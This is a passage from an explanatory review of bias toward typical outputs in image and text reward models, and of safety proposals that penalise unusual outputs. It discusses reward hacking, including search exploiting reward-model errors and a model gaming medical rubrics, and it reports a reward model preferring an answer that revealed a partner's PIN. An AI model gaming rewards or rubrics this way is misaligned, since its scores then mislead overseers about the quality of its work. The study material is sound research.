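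A developer could also keep a model of general taste and combine it with a separate score for how well the picture fits the prompt. DanceFlux's developers added CLIP's score to HPSv2.1's, but DanceFlux still failed on most of the unusual prompts, possibly because CLIP's score had too little weight.

### Who appears in a picture of a doctor

A picture can be unusual even when the prompt didn't ask for an unusual one. "A photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex or race, so pictures of a woman and of a man satisfy it equally. Abdel Magid and colleagues used sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or sex of the person shown and compared the scores they received for the same prompt. For prompts that named an occupation, the researchers subtracted the average score for men from the average score for women and compared the difference with the percentage of people in that job in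 the United States who are women.

The two tended to rise together. The reward models usually scored men higher for occupations in which most workers are men, and women higher for occupations in which most are women. This is close to a direct test of prototype bias, because the pictures are equally valid and employment figures measure typicality independently of anyone's taste. The test is imperfect because the pictures in a set could also differ in details such as earrings or the background. The effect was weaker for a set of pictures showing uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these details were better evidence of the occupation.

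Frequency does not fully explain the scores. In many occupations where most workers are women, the reward models still scored men higher, but they did not score women higher in occupations where most workers are men. Two models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest across many kinds of prompt, including unflattering ones such as "dishonest". A model that favoured whoever best fitted the description would have changed its ranking with the prompt.

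Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer uses the scores to improve a picture. The image generator they used starts from random noise, and different noise produces a different picture. They searched for starting noise that made the prompt "a photo of a doctor" produce, for example, a picture of an Asian woman. Then they adjusted that noise step by step to raise the reward, without changing the prompt or the generator.

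With HPS as the reward, 89.2% of the pictures that did not show a White person at the start showed one by the end, according to an automatic classifier. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Pictures that already showed a White person almost always continued to.

The generator could have caused some of this. If it mostly produces pictures of White doctors, almost any change to a carefully chosen noise pattern might bring back its usual picture. To test this, the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the reward instead. The pictures changed race much less often, so the reward seems to cause much of the shift. CLIP's 36.2% can't come from preference training, since CLIP had none. It may come from the captioned pictures CLIP learned from, or partly from the generator. The higher figures for HPS and ImageReward suggest that human preferences added to the effect, though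 the models also differ in other ways.

Optimising pictures for a reward does not always make them more typical. When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised pictures for a higher PickScore reward, the share that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. PickScore learned from the choices of anonymous users of a web application. Most photographs of people at work or holding a phone are not sexual, so the increase seems to reflect those users' taste more than a tendency to favour typical pictures.

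### The same answer in African American Language

Reward models for text can also give an answer a lower score because of the dialect it is written in. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tests this with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The researchers took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The researchers translated all three into African American Language using rules that change grammar and spelling but aim to preserve the meaning, so the better answer should have remained the better one.

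All 17 reward models tested chose the better answer less often after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, and the largest drop was 7 percentage points. Some errors were serious. One model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but after translation it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

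Both answers in a pair were in the same dialect, so a uniform penalty for the dialect would have lowered both scores without changing their order. The drop in accuracy instead suggests that the models were worse at judging the content of translated text.

In a separate test, Mire and colleagues compared each model's scores for the same answer in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (roughly medium to large). If the translation preserved the meaning, the two versions are equally valid, and the lower score is an example of prototype bias.

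The translations may partly explain this, however. In an earlier study, speakers of the dialect rated text produced by the spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model may mark down awkward text in any dialect. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 texts that people had written or said in African American Language, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. Six of the models scored the translations higher, nine scored the originals higher, and two showed no significant difference.

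Reward models usually score answers to prompts, but most of the human texts came from social media and had no prompt. The results on these texts still weaken the claim that reward models mark down the dialect itself. A better test would use answers that speakers of the dialect wrote to real prompts.

Mire and colleagues also found that when the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored a reply in mainstream English above one in the same dialect as the prompt. Whether this is an error depends on what users want. They cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Users who write in a dialect are not necessarily asking for a reply in it, so their preference is less clear than that of users who ask for a blurred picture.

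Mire and colleagues consider it plausible that the reward models mark down African American Language at least partly because it is rare in their training data. They ran a classifier for the dialect on the public preference data behind most of the models, and the texts scored 5% to 8% on average, compared with 39% for texts that people had produced in the dialect. Raters could also have contributed, since listeners from outside the community often hear the dialect as rude. The study has no equivalent of CLIP, a model from before preference training whose scores would help separate these explanations.

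### A familiar saying instead of the requested answer

An older study, *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), found a parallel in text to the unwanted sharp picture. It identified six patterns in the mistakes of language models that judge answers. One is familiar knowledge bias, in which a judge prefers an answer containing a well-known fact or idiom to one that follows the instruction. For example, if a user asked for a new ending to "The early bird catches the worm", a judge with this bias would prefer an answer that keeps the original ending.

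Park and colleagues wrote or selected test cases for each pattern and presented every case twice, with the answers in both orders. The familiar knowledge test had only 12 cases, so 24 trials. AutoJ, a model trained specifically to judge answers, was right in 5 of them, GPT-3.5 in 11, and GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, in 23. Among the reward models, Eurus was right in 8 trials and two others in 22 each. They also trained a separate model partly on pairs meant to correct such biases, then merged it with one of the two reward models that had scored 22. The merged model was right in only 14 trials, although its average over all six patterns was higher than the original's.

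These figures come from only 12 cases, so they can only show that the error existed. GPT-4o's result suggests that more capable judges had largely stopped making it by 2024, at least in cases as simple as these. Park and colleagues found their six patterns by inspecting mistakes manually, so they may have missed others. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) has since automated the search for unknown biases in language models that act as judges.

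### Taste, frequency and misunderstanding

The studies differ in how well they can separate the possible causes, mainly because only some of them include a model without preference training.

| Result | Most likely cause | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models reject requested blur, clashing colours and sadness | Rater taste | CLIP and BLIP usually choose the right picture |
| Attractive faces score higher | Rater taste | Raters show the same preference, and CLIP does not |
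| Scores for men and women follow employment shares | Frequency in training data | The preferred sex changes with the occupation |
| Optimisation makes people White | Frequency and rater taste | It happens with CLIP, but much more with HPS and ImageReward |
| Accuracy falls on African American Language | Misunderstanding, probably because the dialect is rare in the data | Both answers are in the same dialect |
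| The same answer scores lower in African American Language | Unclear | Human-written texts give mixed results |
| Judges prefer familiar sayings | Misunderstanding or frequency | A more capable model rarely makes the error |

A preference for the familiar is hard to separate from misunderstanding because a model has fewer chances to learn about things that are rare in its data. A judge may prefer the worm because it has seen that ending thousands of times, or because it missed the word "new" in the instruction. One way to find out is to ask the judge what the instruction requires before it chooses. If it answers correctly and still prefers the worm, familiarity is the more likely explanation.

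Rater taste also differs from a preference for typical things. Guo and colleagues measured how far a picture departs from conventional beauty, not how common it is. A dramatic sunset over a spotless beach is conventionally beautiful, but most photographs of beaches look nothing like it. It is closer to an ideal than to an average, like the diet food with the fewest calories. HPSv3 might therefore score a dull snapshot below a spectacular picture even though the snapshot is more typical, which would be a bias towards the ideal rather than the prototype. The occupation scores are the best evidence here of prototype bias in the strict sense, because the pictures were equally valid and Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the scores with how common each kind of worker is.

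## Penalising the unusual on purpose

A reward model is wrong to mark down a blurred picture when the user asked for blur. But some AI safety researchers want machines to avoid unusual outputs, because they worry more about accepting bad outputs than rejecting good ones. A machine that searches hard for high-scoring outputs may find a kind of failure that nobody thought to include among the examples, and preventing that may be worth rejecting some valid results.

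### A boundary close to the examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed that machines learn "conservative" concepts. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on a former reference website, illustrates the idea with numbers. A learner hears that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit:

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
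|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The first rule is the simplest, but it accepts numbers very unlike the examples, such as −1. The last is the narrowest, but it is only a list. Yudkowsky wants a rule that is fairly simple and accepts as little else as possible, such as the second or third. The size principle also favours small categories, but only as a way to infer what the person meant. A conservative learner would choose the smaller category even if the evidence suggested that the person meant the larger one.

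His main example is a machine that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose it sees five burritos and five other objects, none of them poisonous. The simplest rule that separates the two groups need not involve poison, so the machine might accept a burrito containing botulinum toxin. Showing it one poisoned burrito as a failure might not teach it to avoid other poisons, such as ricin. But all five good burritos are free of every poison, so a boundary drawn closely around them could exclude burritos containing poisons that nobody listed.

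The boundary of the learned concept must still include new examples. Taylor (2016) discusses a machine that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 scanned examples and 10,000 other objects. If it uses the simplest concept, it might make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheap. If it uses the narrowest, it might refuse to make any because it can't copy an example exactly. Taylor says it is not yet clear what a reasonable concept between these extremes would be.

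The household robot would face the same problem. A boundary close to the user's photographs might exclude a table with no chairs, but it could also exclude the round table, because neither appears in the photographs.

### Why a search finds the mistakes

The argument for accepting this loss depends on how the machine found the unusual output. Suppose 1% of the tables a robot considers have candles and a tablecloth but no chairs, and the reward model mistakenly scores these above every good table. A table picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of these, but the best-scoring of eight has an 8% chance, and the best-scoring of 512 has a 99% chance. An unusual output that a search selected for its high score therefore deserves more suspicion than the same output found at random.

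Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives a version in which the errors are random. Five options are each worth $10, and the machine's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. A machine that picks the highest estimate will choose a bad option about 90% of the time, because at least one of the five noisier estimates is usually far too high. With only one option of each kind, it would choose the bad one 38% of the time.

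Subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate reduces the 90% to about 5%. But this also penalises good options that are hard to assess. If the five bad options were replaced by a single good one worth $50 whose estimate was just as uncertain, the machine would choose it about 65% of the time without the deduction and 6% with it.

*Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a forum post on the burrito problem, offers a way to limit the harm from a search. Let b(x) be the probability that ordinary burrito-making produces burrito x, and f(x) the probability that the machine produces it. The post measures the machine's "bits of unnaturalness" by the largest ratio between them:

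u = log2 of the maximum of f(x) / b(x)

The machine's expected harm is then at most 2^u times that of ordinary burrito-making. Picking the best of 512 can make an output at most 512 times as likely, so u is at most 9. This bound is only reassuring if harm from ordinary burrito-making is very rare. The post also acknowledges that many unusual burritos are harmless, and that a strict limit could paralyse the machine, since any new way of making burritos produces some that were previously improbable.

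### Lowering the score of unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built a system that penalises unfamiliar answers. A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, writes up to 512 answers to a problem. A reward model scores each answer, then the system subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity and selects the answer with the highest remaining score.

To measure familiarity, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features, the numbers it computes partway through reading an answer. The training data consisted of Llama's own answers to school maths problems. The network predicts the features well for answers like these and badly for others, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The final score is:

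score = reward − λ · prediction error

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues also tried predicting the features of a random network. At 512 answers, this reached at most 74.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features, so the penalty's success depends on which kinds of unfamiliarity it measures. A blunter penalty might not distinguish between kinds of unfamiliarity at all. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that an extreme penalty on answers improbable under a reference model penalises all departures from that model equally.

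The table shows each method's best accuracy with any number of answers, followed by its accuracy with 512 answers. The familiarity network was trained only on problems of the first kind.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
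| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell as the search grew, consistent with the argument about searches. The penalty prevented much of this fall. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar answer worked best.

Yu and colleagues do not report how many correct but unusual answers the penalty eliminated. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy at 512 answers by 9.6 percentage points, but this is a net figure. The penalty could, for example, have corrected mistakes on 12.6% of the problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 3%.

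The test also suited the method. The instructions required the final number in a particular format, and Yu and colleagues say that familiarity helps partly by filtering out answers that ignore this format. Those answers were unusual, but they also broke an instruction. A harder test would check whether the penalty lowers the scores of correct, properly formatted answers that use an uncommon method.

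### How sure to be before accepting

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a valid output is worth V, an invalid one costs H, and rejecting an output costs nothing. If the output has probability p of being valid, accepting it is worth pV − (1 − p)H on average. This is positive when:

p > H / (V + H)

If V and H are equal, the machine should accept anything more than 50% likely to be valid. If H is 99 times V, the threshold rises to 99%. A comment on the Arbital entry suggests training a classifier with a penalty 100 times as large for false acceptances as for false rejections, which also gives a threshold of about 99% if valid and invalid cases are equally common.

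A 90% chance of being valid is enough to accept an unusual poem, where a failure wastes a minute of reading, but not an unusual wiring plan, where a failure could start a fire. Rejecting the wiring plan is prototype bias only if the reward model's 90% estimate is too low because the plan looks unfamiliar, for example if the model gives an equally sound conventional plan 99.9%.

A developer can estimate validity as accurately as possible, then set the threshold for each task according to how much caution it needs. Yu and colleagues instead build the caution into the score, so a value of the penalty weight λ that suits wiring plans would be too strict for poems.

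The rule must also use the probability that an output is valid given that a search selected it. In the example of the missing chairs, a randomly chosen table has chairs 99% of the time, but the best of 512 has them less than 1% of the time. If a developer used the 99% figure for tables selected by search, almost all the tables they accepted would lack chairs.

A machine that rejects an unusual output can sometimes supply a conventional one instead. If the conventional output is certain to be valid and is worth V, a successful unusual one must be worth more than V to justify any risk. Suppose a successful original poem would be worth 3V and a failed one −0.1V. The machine should attempt the original poem if it is more than about 35% likely to succeed. If a failed poem were worth −99V, the threshold would be 98%.

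### When a test can catch the mistakes

Caution is of little use if a reliable test can reject every invalid output. A commenter on Arbital makes a related objection to the burrito proposal, arguing that if developers can run a process that identifies burritos, and a machine can learn what is "definitely a burrito", the machine can earn a high reward by making those, without any special work on conservative concepts.

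Mathematical proofs come close to this ideal because software can check every step. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) therefore gave unusual correct proofs a higher reward instead of penalising them. They found that a standard training method mostly reinforced correct proofs that the model was already likely to write, and almost never the rarest ones. In their version, the model writes 32 attempts per problem. A correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable attempt and about 0.99 if it is the least probable, while a wrong proof gets no reward, however unusual it is.

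The model that He and colleagues rewarded for rare proofs solved 8,065 of 9,600 problems during training, compared with 7,860 using the standard method. But they had also changed other settings, and a version with those changes and the ordinary reward solved 8,008. Rewarding rare proofs therefore accounts for only about 57 of the 205 extra problems. It also slightly reduced the chance of success when the model had only one or two attempts.

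Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, reward unusual methods instead of unusual wording. A language model groups attempts at the same problem by their overall strategy. If six correct solutions to an equation use the quadratic formula and one uses factoring, the factoring solution counts up to six times as much as each of the others. Wrong answers still count against the model being trained.

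The measure was the chance that at least one of k attempts was right, averaged over values of k up to 64. For one model, this rose from 0.116 with ordinary training to 0.160 on competition mathematics, but only from 0.560 to 0.564 on medical cases. The medical result also needs more care because a correct diagnosis does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound. An unusual but faulty argument could still earn the bonus.

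### When the usual action is harmful

Most tasks have no such test, so the case for caution rests on typicality as a sign of safety. But a typical method can still be plainly harmful, as one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows. A machine whose goal is to produce smiles might fill the available space with microscopic smiling faces. A conservative machine would stick to producing smiles on real people by familiar means, but Arbital acknowledges that those means could include "existing drugs like heroin". Yudkowsky presents this as an improvement on the microscopic faces, not as a solution.

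A usual action can also become harmful when the situation changes. A robot that always serves peanuts with drinks would endanger a guest with a peanut allergy, but serving drinks without them might be unusual. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied small language models in a puzzle world where a familiar rule stops working. When the right action was rare, each training run learned it everywhere or not at all. The models attempted puzzles in groups, and a run had about an even chance of learning the action when that action was expected to win in about 35 groups. A penalty on unusual actions could lower that number and so keep the model from learning the safe response.

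Harmful actions may also not be unusual enough for the penalty to prevent them. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for moving away from a base model gives little protection in new situations, because an imitative model's predictions of what people would do there are uncertain. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% probability. A model that always takes the action diverges from the imitator by log(100), or about 4.6. With a penalty strength of 0.1, this subtracts 0.46 from the reward, which a large enough error in the reward could outweigh.

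Cohen and colleagues prove that a model can earn almost the maximum reward in such situations while staying fairly close to an idealised imitator, however safe the people being imitated are. When they trained a language model in this way, its behaviour was bad but not catastrophic.

A powerful search could also exploit the measure of familiarity by finding an output that resembles the examples in every feature the measure tracks but is dangerous because of a feature it leaves out.

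### Asking the user

A machine that is unsure can also ask. Suppose a question costs A and the user always answers correctly. Asking is then worth pV − A, because the machine goes ahead only if the output is valid. This is better than rejecting if p is greater than A/V, and better than accepting if 1 − p is greater than A/H. With V set to 1 and A to 0.05:

| Cost of an invalid output (H) | Accept without asking if p is above | Reject without asking if p is below |
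|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 99 | 99.95% | 5% |

For a dangerous task, the machine should ask about nearly everything it would otherwise have rejected as too uncertain, so it no longer has to discard an output with a 90% chance of being valid.

Taylor describes KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which asks in this way. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still seems plausible and gives an answer only when all of them agree. After ten photographs of ordinary tables, the robot might still find both the narrow and the broad reading of its instruction plausible. The two readings disagree about the round table, so the robot asks the user. If the user approves, the robot can rule out the narrow reading and accept all 80 unusual arrangements. But if each arrangement could be valid or invalid independently of the others, the robot could need to ask 80 questions. Taylor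 notes that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is correct.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a more general result about an idealised agent with a human mentor. The agent considers the most probable models of the world until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. If the mentor seems likely to do better, the agent lets the mentor act. With a high enough threshold, the agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. Over time it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. The agent requires far too much computation to build, but the proof shows that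 a cautious machine need not depend on its user permanently or be less capable than them.

Yudkowsky also suggests having the system ask the user about individual steps. If the best plan for making a burrito involves an unfamiliar machine, the system could flag that step for the user to check. This works only if the user can judge the step. Most people can see that a round table with four places is fine, but they can't tell by looking whether an unfamiliar process has left poison in a burrito.

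## Adding written rules or atypical examples

The robot could skip many of its questions if the user sent a rule with the photographs, saying that each of four people needs a seat, something to eat from, something to eat with and a glass. But the rule helps only if the robot gives it priority over the photographs, and people who receive both instructions and an example often follow the example rather than the instructions.

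### When the instructions and the example disagree

In 1986 the psychologists LeFevre and Dixon gave people written instructions for solving inductive reasoning problems, along with a worked example that conflicted with the instructions. The researchers could tell from people's answers which one they had used. In six experiments, most participants consistently followed the example and disregarded the instructions. Day, Motz and Goldstone (2015) report in *The Cognitive Costs of Context* that over 90% of participants did this.

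A written rule therefore doesn't automatically take priority. But the household case is milder, because the photographs don't contradict the rule. Both a rectangular table with four settings and the round one satisfy it. The user needs to know whether an example can narrow a rule that it satisfies.

Day and colleagues found a small effect of this kind among 1,066 psychology students. The students all learned the same methods for calculating a mean, a median and a mode, using either maths grades or quality tests on lamps as the example. Some versions added a story, such as one that cast the reader as a statistician visiting a classroom where a fight had broken out over how to summarise the scores. A later exam had two questions about grades and two about lamps. On the subject they had not trained on, students who had read a story improved by 0.31 questions on average, compared with 0.40 for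 the others. The story made no such difference on the subject they had trained on. The result was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that vivid details can make a general method harder to apply beyond its first example.

Unless a robot treats a written rule as final, a bad enough assumption about how its user chose the example photographs can also outweigh the rule. Suppose the robot has seen ten photographs of ordinary tables and assumes that its user picked uniformly from the acceptable arrangements. It then favours the narrow reading, that the user wants only the 20 ordinary arrangements, over the broad reading, that the user wants all 100, by 9.8 million to 1. If a user who wanted only the 20 would state the broad rule a thousandth as often as a user who wanted all 100, hearing that rule still leaves the odds at about 9,800 to 1 for the narrow reading. If the robot knew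 that its user picks ordinary tables 90% of the time, the same rule would leave the odds at about 350 to 1 for the broad reading.

Repeated demonstrations that contradict an instruction can also shift a language model from following the instruction to following the pattern, according to work by Camassa and Shiller cited in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026). Standard capability tests did not predict well which models would do this.

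### What words convey that examples cannot

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) directly compared teaching by language with teaching by demonstration. In the first experiment, 208 pairs of people played an online game with shapes that were pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Each of the eight kinds of shape was worth either plus one or minus one point. Only the teacher could see the values, and only the learner could collect the shapes. After each of ten rounds, half of the teachers typed messages to the learner, while the others replayed the round themselves as a demonstration. At the end, the learners said what each kind of shape was worth.

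Typed messages worked better than demonstrations, especially for complicated rules. When one feature determined a shape's value, the fitted model implies that the odds of a learner valuing the shape correctly were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations. The ratio was about 2.3 for rules with two features and about 3.6 for the hardest rules, which used all three.

A demonstration doesn't show which of a shape's features make it valuable. Suppose the valuable shapes are filled pink ones and hollow blue ones, and the teacher collects a filled pink square and a filled pink triangle. The learner now knows the value of two of the eight kinds of shape, which leaves 2^6, or 64, possible combinations of values for the other six. One of the simplest is that everything pink is valuable, and a learner who settled on it would pass over the hollow blue shapes, although they are worth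 just as much. A teacher who types "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" leaves no doubt about any of the eight. Sumers and colleagues found that people who learned from demonstrations tended to infer rules that were too simple, though the evidence that they differed from people taught in writing was weak.

In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers saw only where the valuable shapes were, not their colour, shape or fill. Their messages became much less effective because the teachers couldn't name the features that mattered and had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative". Demonstrations worked about as well as before. Three-quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score for that round, which a teacher can do without knowing what the valuable shapes have in common.

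People who specify a goal by examples are often like those teachers, because they can't name the features that make a joke or an answer good. Language clearly helps with laying a table, where the user can say that the table's shape doesn't matter, but it helps less when nobody can write the rule.

A verbal lesson can also leave out most of what is valuable. In an earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who could type began with the most valuable objects, "pink circles", and mentioned other useful facts later or never. A learner who heard only about pink circles would know little about the other objects. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that, with simulated agents, demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language worked better on hard ones. Language also held up better when the teachers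 were less competent.

### Reward models that read the criteria

Developers can give a reward model written criteria along with the output it scores. A common form is a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should do. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models trained on scores from such checklists clearly outperformed models trained on ordinary rating-scale scores.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to apply whatever principle it receives. It reads the principle, the prompt and several answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. The training data used 150 principles, such as favouring clear language without jargon, and four large language models judged the answers.

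The most relevant test is RM-Bench, whose hard version pairs a correct, concise answer with a wrong one that is more detailed and better formatted. In the easy version, the correct answer is the more detailed and better formatted one. Yu and colleagues instructed their model to put factual accuracy before style and length.

| Model | How it was trained | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | On preferences | 89.3% | 52.6% |
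| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | On preferences | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | No reward training | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| RewardAnything, 8 billion parameters | To apply written principles | 89.4% | 84.4% |

Skywork did as well as RewardAnything when the correct answer looked good, but hardly better than chance on the hard version, where the wrong answer looked good. The written principle can't explain the whole difference on the hard version. RewardAnything started from Qwen3, which scored 74.4% without any reward training, and this accounts for about 22 of the 32 points separating RewardAnything from Skywork. Qwen3 can reason before it answers, while Skywork only produces a score, so reasoning may explain much of the gap. Running RewardAnything on the same pairs with and without the principle would isolate the principle's effect.

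When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from training and use, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 67.4%. But they measured this on their own benchmark, where the correct ranking depends on the principle. A model that isn't given the principle is bound to do worse there, whether or not it favours typical answers.

Two studies report smaller or less direct gains. In *UniCreative* (2026), a reward model that writes its own criteria for each creative-writing request agreed with a benchmark's verdicts 80.7% of the time, compared with about 78% for the best models that only give scores. But if the people behind such verdicts favour familiar stories, higher agreement could mean more prototype bias. *C2* (2026) trained reward models on both helpful and misleading rubrics. Its version of Qwen3 averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, about the same as a model that received rubrics from a system four times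 as large.

None of these comparisons selected answers for being valid but unusual. RM-Bench comes closest because it includes plain correct answers, but it compares them with wrong ones, so it tests whether polish can hide an error. The picture tests show more directly that a written requirement isn't enough if training has led a model to give other things more weight. HPSv3 was given the request for blur and still scored clean pictures higher.

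Rubrics can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting bad answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on rubric scores for medical questions, then checked its answers against physicians' criteria. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, training raised the answers' rubric coverage by 5.5 points but lowered their score on the physicians' criteria by 28.1 points. With a second judge, from the same family as the model that had supplied the training reward, coverage rose by 17.7 points and the physicians' score fell by only 8.2. A robot could similarly exploit a table-setting checklist by putting all four glasses on one chair.

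### Reading the rule through typical cases

Even a complete written rule can produce the same bias as the photographs, because people also have typical cases in mind for words. The table rule requires a seat for each person. Suppose the robot sets a low table and puts four cushions around it on the floor. Each guest has somewhere to sit, and the user would be happy to eat there. But a judge who takes "seat" to mean "chair", because chairs are the seats that come to mind, would decide that the robot broke the rule.

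The user could add a rule that cushions count, but someone might then wonder whether a garden wall or a bed does. Hart's rule banning vehicles from a park similarly leaves it unclear whether a toy car is banned. Even a definition may not settle which cases count, since some people doubted that a triangle with unequal sides was really a triangle.

Goworek and Dubossarsky show that ordinary usage can easily undo an explicit definition in a language model. They told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as if it were another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then asked it to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Across 870 pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. But when a sentence using "mouse" in the normal way came between the instruction and the sentence to be completed, the model again gave "mouse" the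 higher probability. A sentence using "letter" in its old sense weakened the effect of the instruction but did not reverse it.

These definitions were arbitrary, and a model may follow a sensible one more consistently, such as "a seat is anything a guest can comfortably sit on". The experiment also tested only one fairly small model. Still, defining a term once at the top of a rubric may not fix its meaning for the rest of the text.

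### Retraining on contrasting pairs

The other remedy is to change the examples. One photograph of a round table can rule out the narrow reading that tables are rectangular. People also vary their examples more when someone tells them what to vary. For a reward model that learns from comparisons, the equivalent is to include pairs in which the usual cue points to the wrong answer.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried this with five features that reward models tend to overvalue: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To measure the problem, they used a language model to rewrite answers with more of one feature, then rewrote the results with less of it. This produced 100 pairs per feature that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagreed with the majority.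 The skew difference is the gap between how often the reward model chose the version with more of the feature and how often people did.

People were slightly less likely to choose answers with these features (average correlation −0.12), while the models were more likely to (+0.36). Part of the cause may be the training data, in which people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one.

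To build the new training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They left the preferred answer unchanged and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected one. For example, if people had preferred a plain explanation of exercise to a worse one, the new pair contained the same plain explanation and a version of the worse one rewritten in jargon. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs for each feature and continued training the reward models on them.

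Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average skew difference fell from 20.5% to 10.0%, though these gains were uneven. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
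| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The retrained models still disagreed with the majority in about a third of pairs, though some of this may be noise, since the judges often disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for lists and flattery to overcorrection, because the original models had not favoured these features more than people did.

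Overcorrection is likely with these pairs because the added feature is always in the losing answer, so the reward model can learn to penalise it in every answer. Similarly, if a developer tried to correct prototype bias only with pairs in which an unusual valid table beats an ordinary invalid one, the reward model might simply learn to score unusual tables higher.

A balanced set avoids this. Suppose a reward model gives a table v points for being valid and t points for being typical. Half of the pairs set a round table with cutlery against a rectangular one without, and the other half set a rectangular table with cutlery against a round one without. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probabilities of choosing the valid table are:

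Valid table is round: 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − t)))

Valid table is rectangular: 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + t)))

When v is 2 and t is 1, the model has a 73% probability of getting the first kind of pair right and a 95% probability for the second, so it gets one pair of each kind right with a probability of about 70%. When t is zero, both probabilities are 88% and the combined probability rises to 78%. For any positive v, the best fit has t at zero. If the data contained only the first kind of pair, training would keep lowering t, even below zero.

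Adding a small number of pairs can have a large effect, good or bad. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed every answer containing a list. The model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list was always preferred, which made up only 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

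Correcting one bias can also leave others in place. Zhang and colleagues tested for formatting bias in the reward model that Park and colleagues had trained to resist six other biases, including the preference for familiar sayings. It chose bold text less often than the model it started from (77.5% of the time instead of 95.5%) but chose lists more often (84% instead of 68.5%). Developers have to suspect a bias before they can write pairs against it, so they need to test for typicality separately.

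### A test with 200 matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues' test of formatting is a good template. They took answers with a feature such as bold text, removed the feature, and had each reward model choose between the two versions. An unbiased model should choose each version about half the time. They used 200 pairs per feature and counted a tie as half a win.

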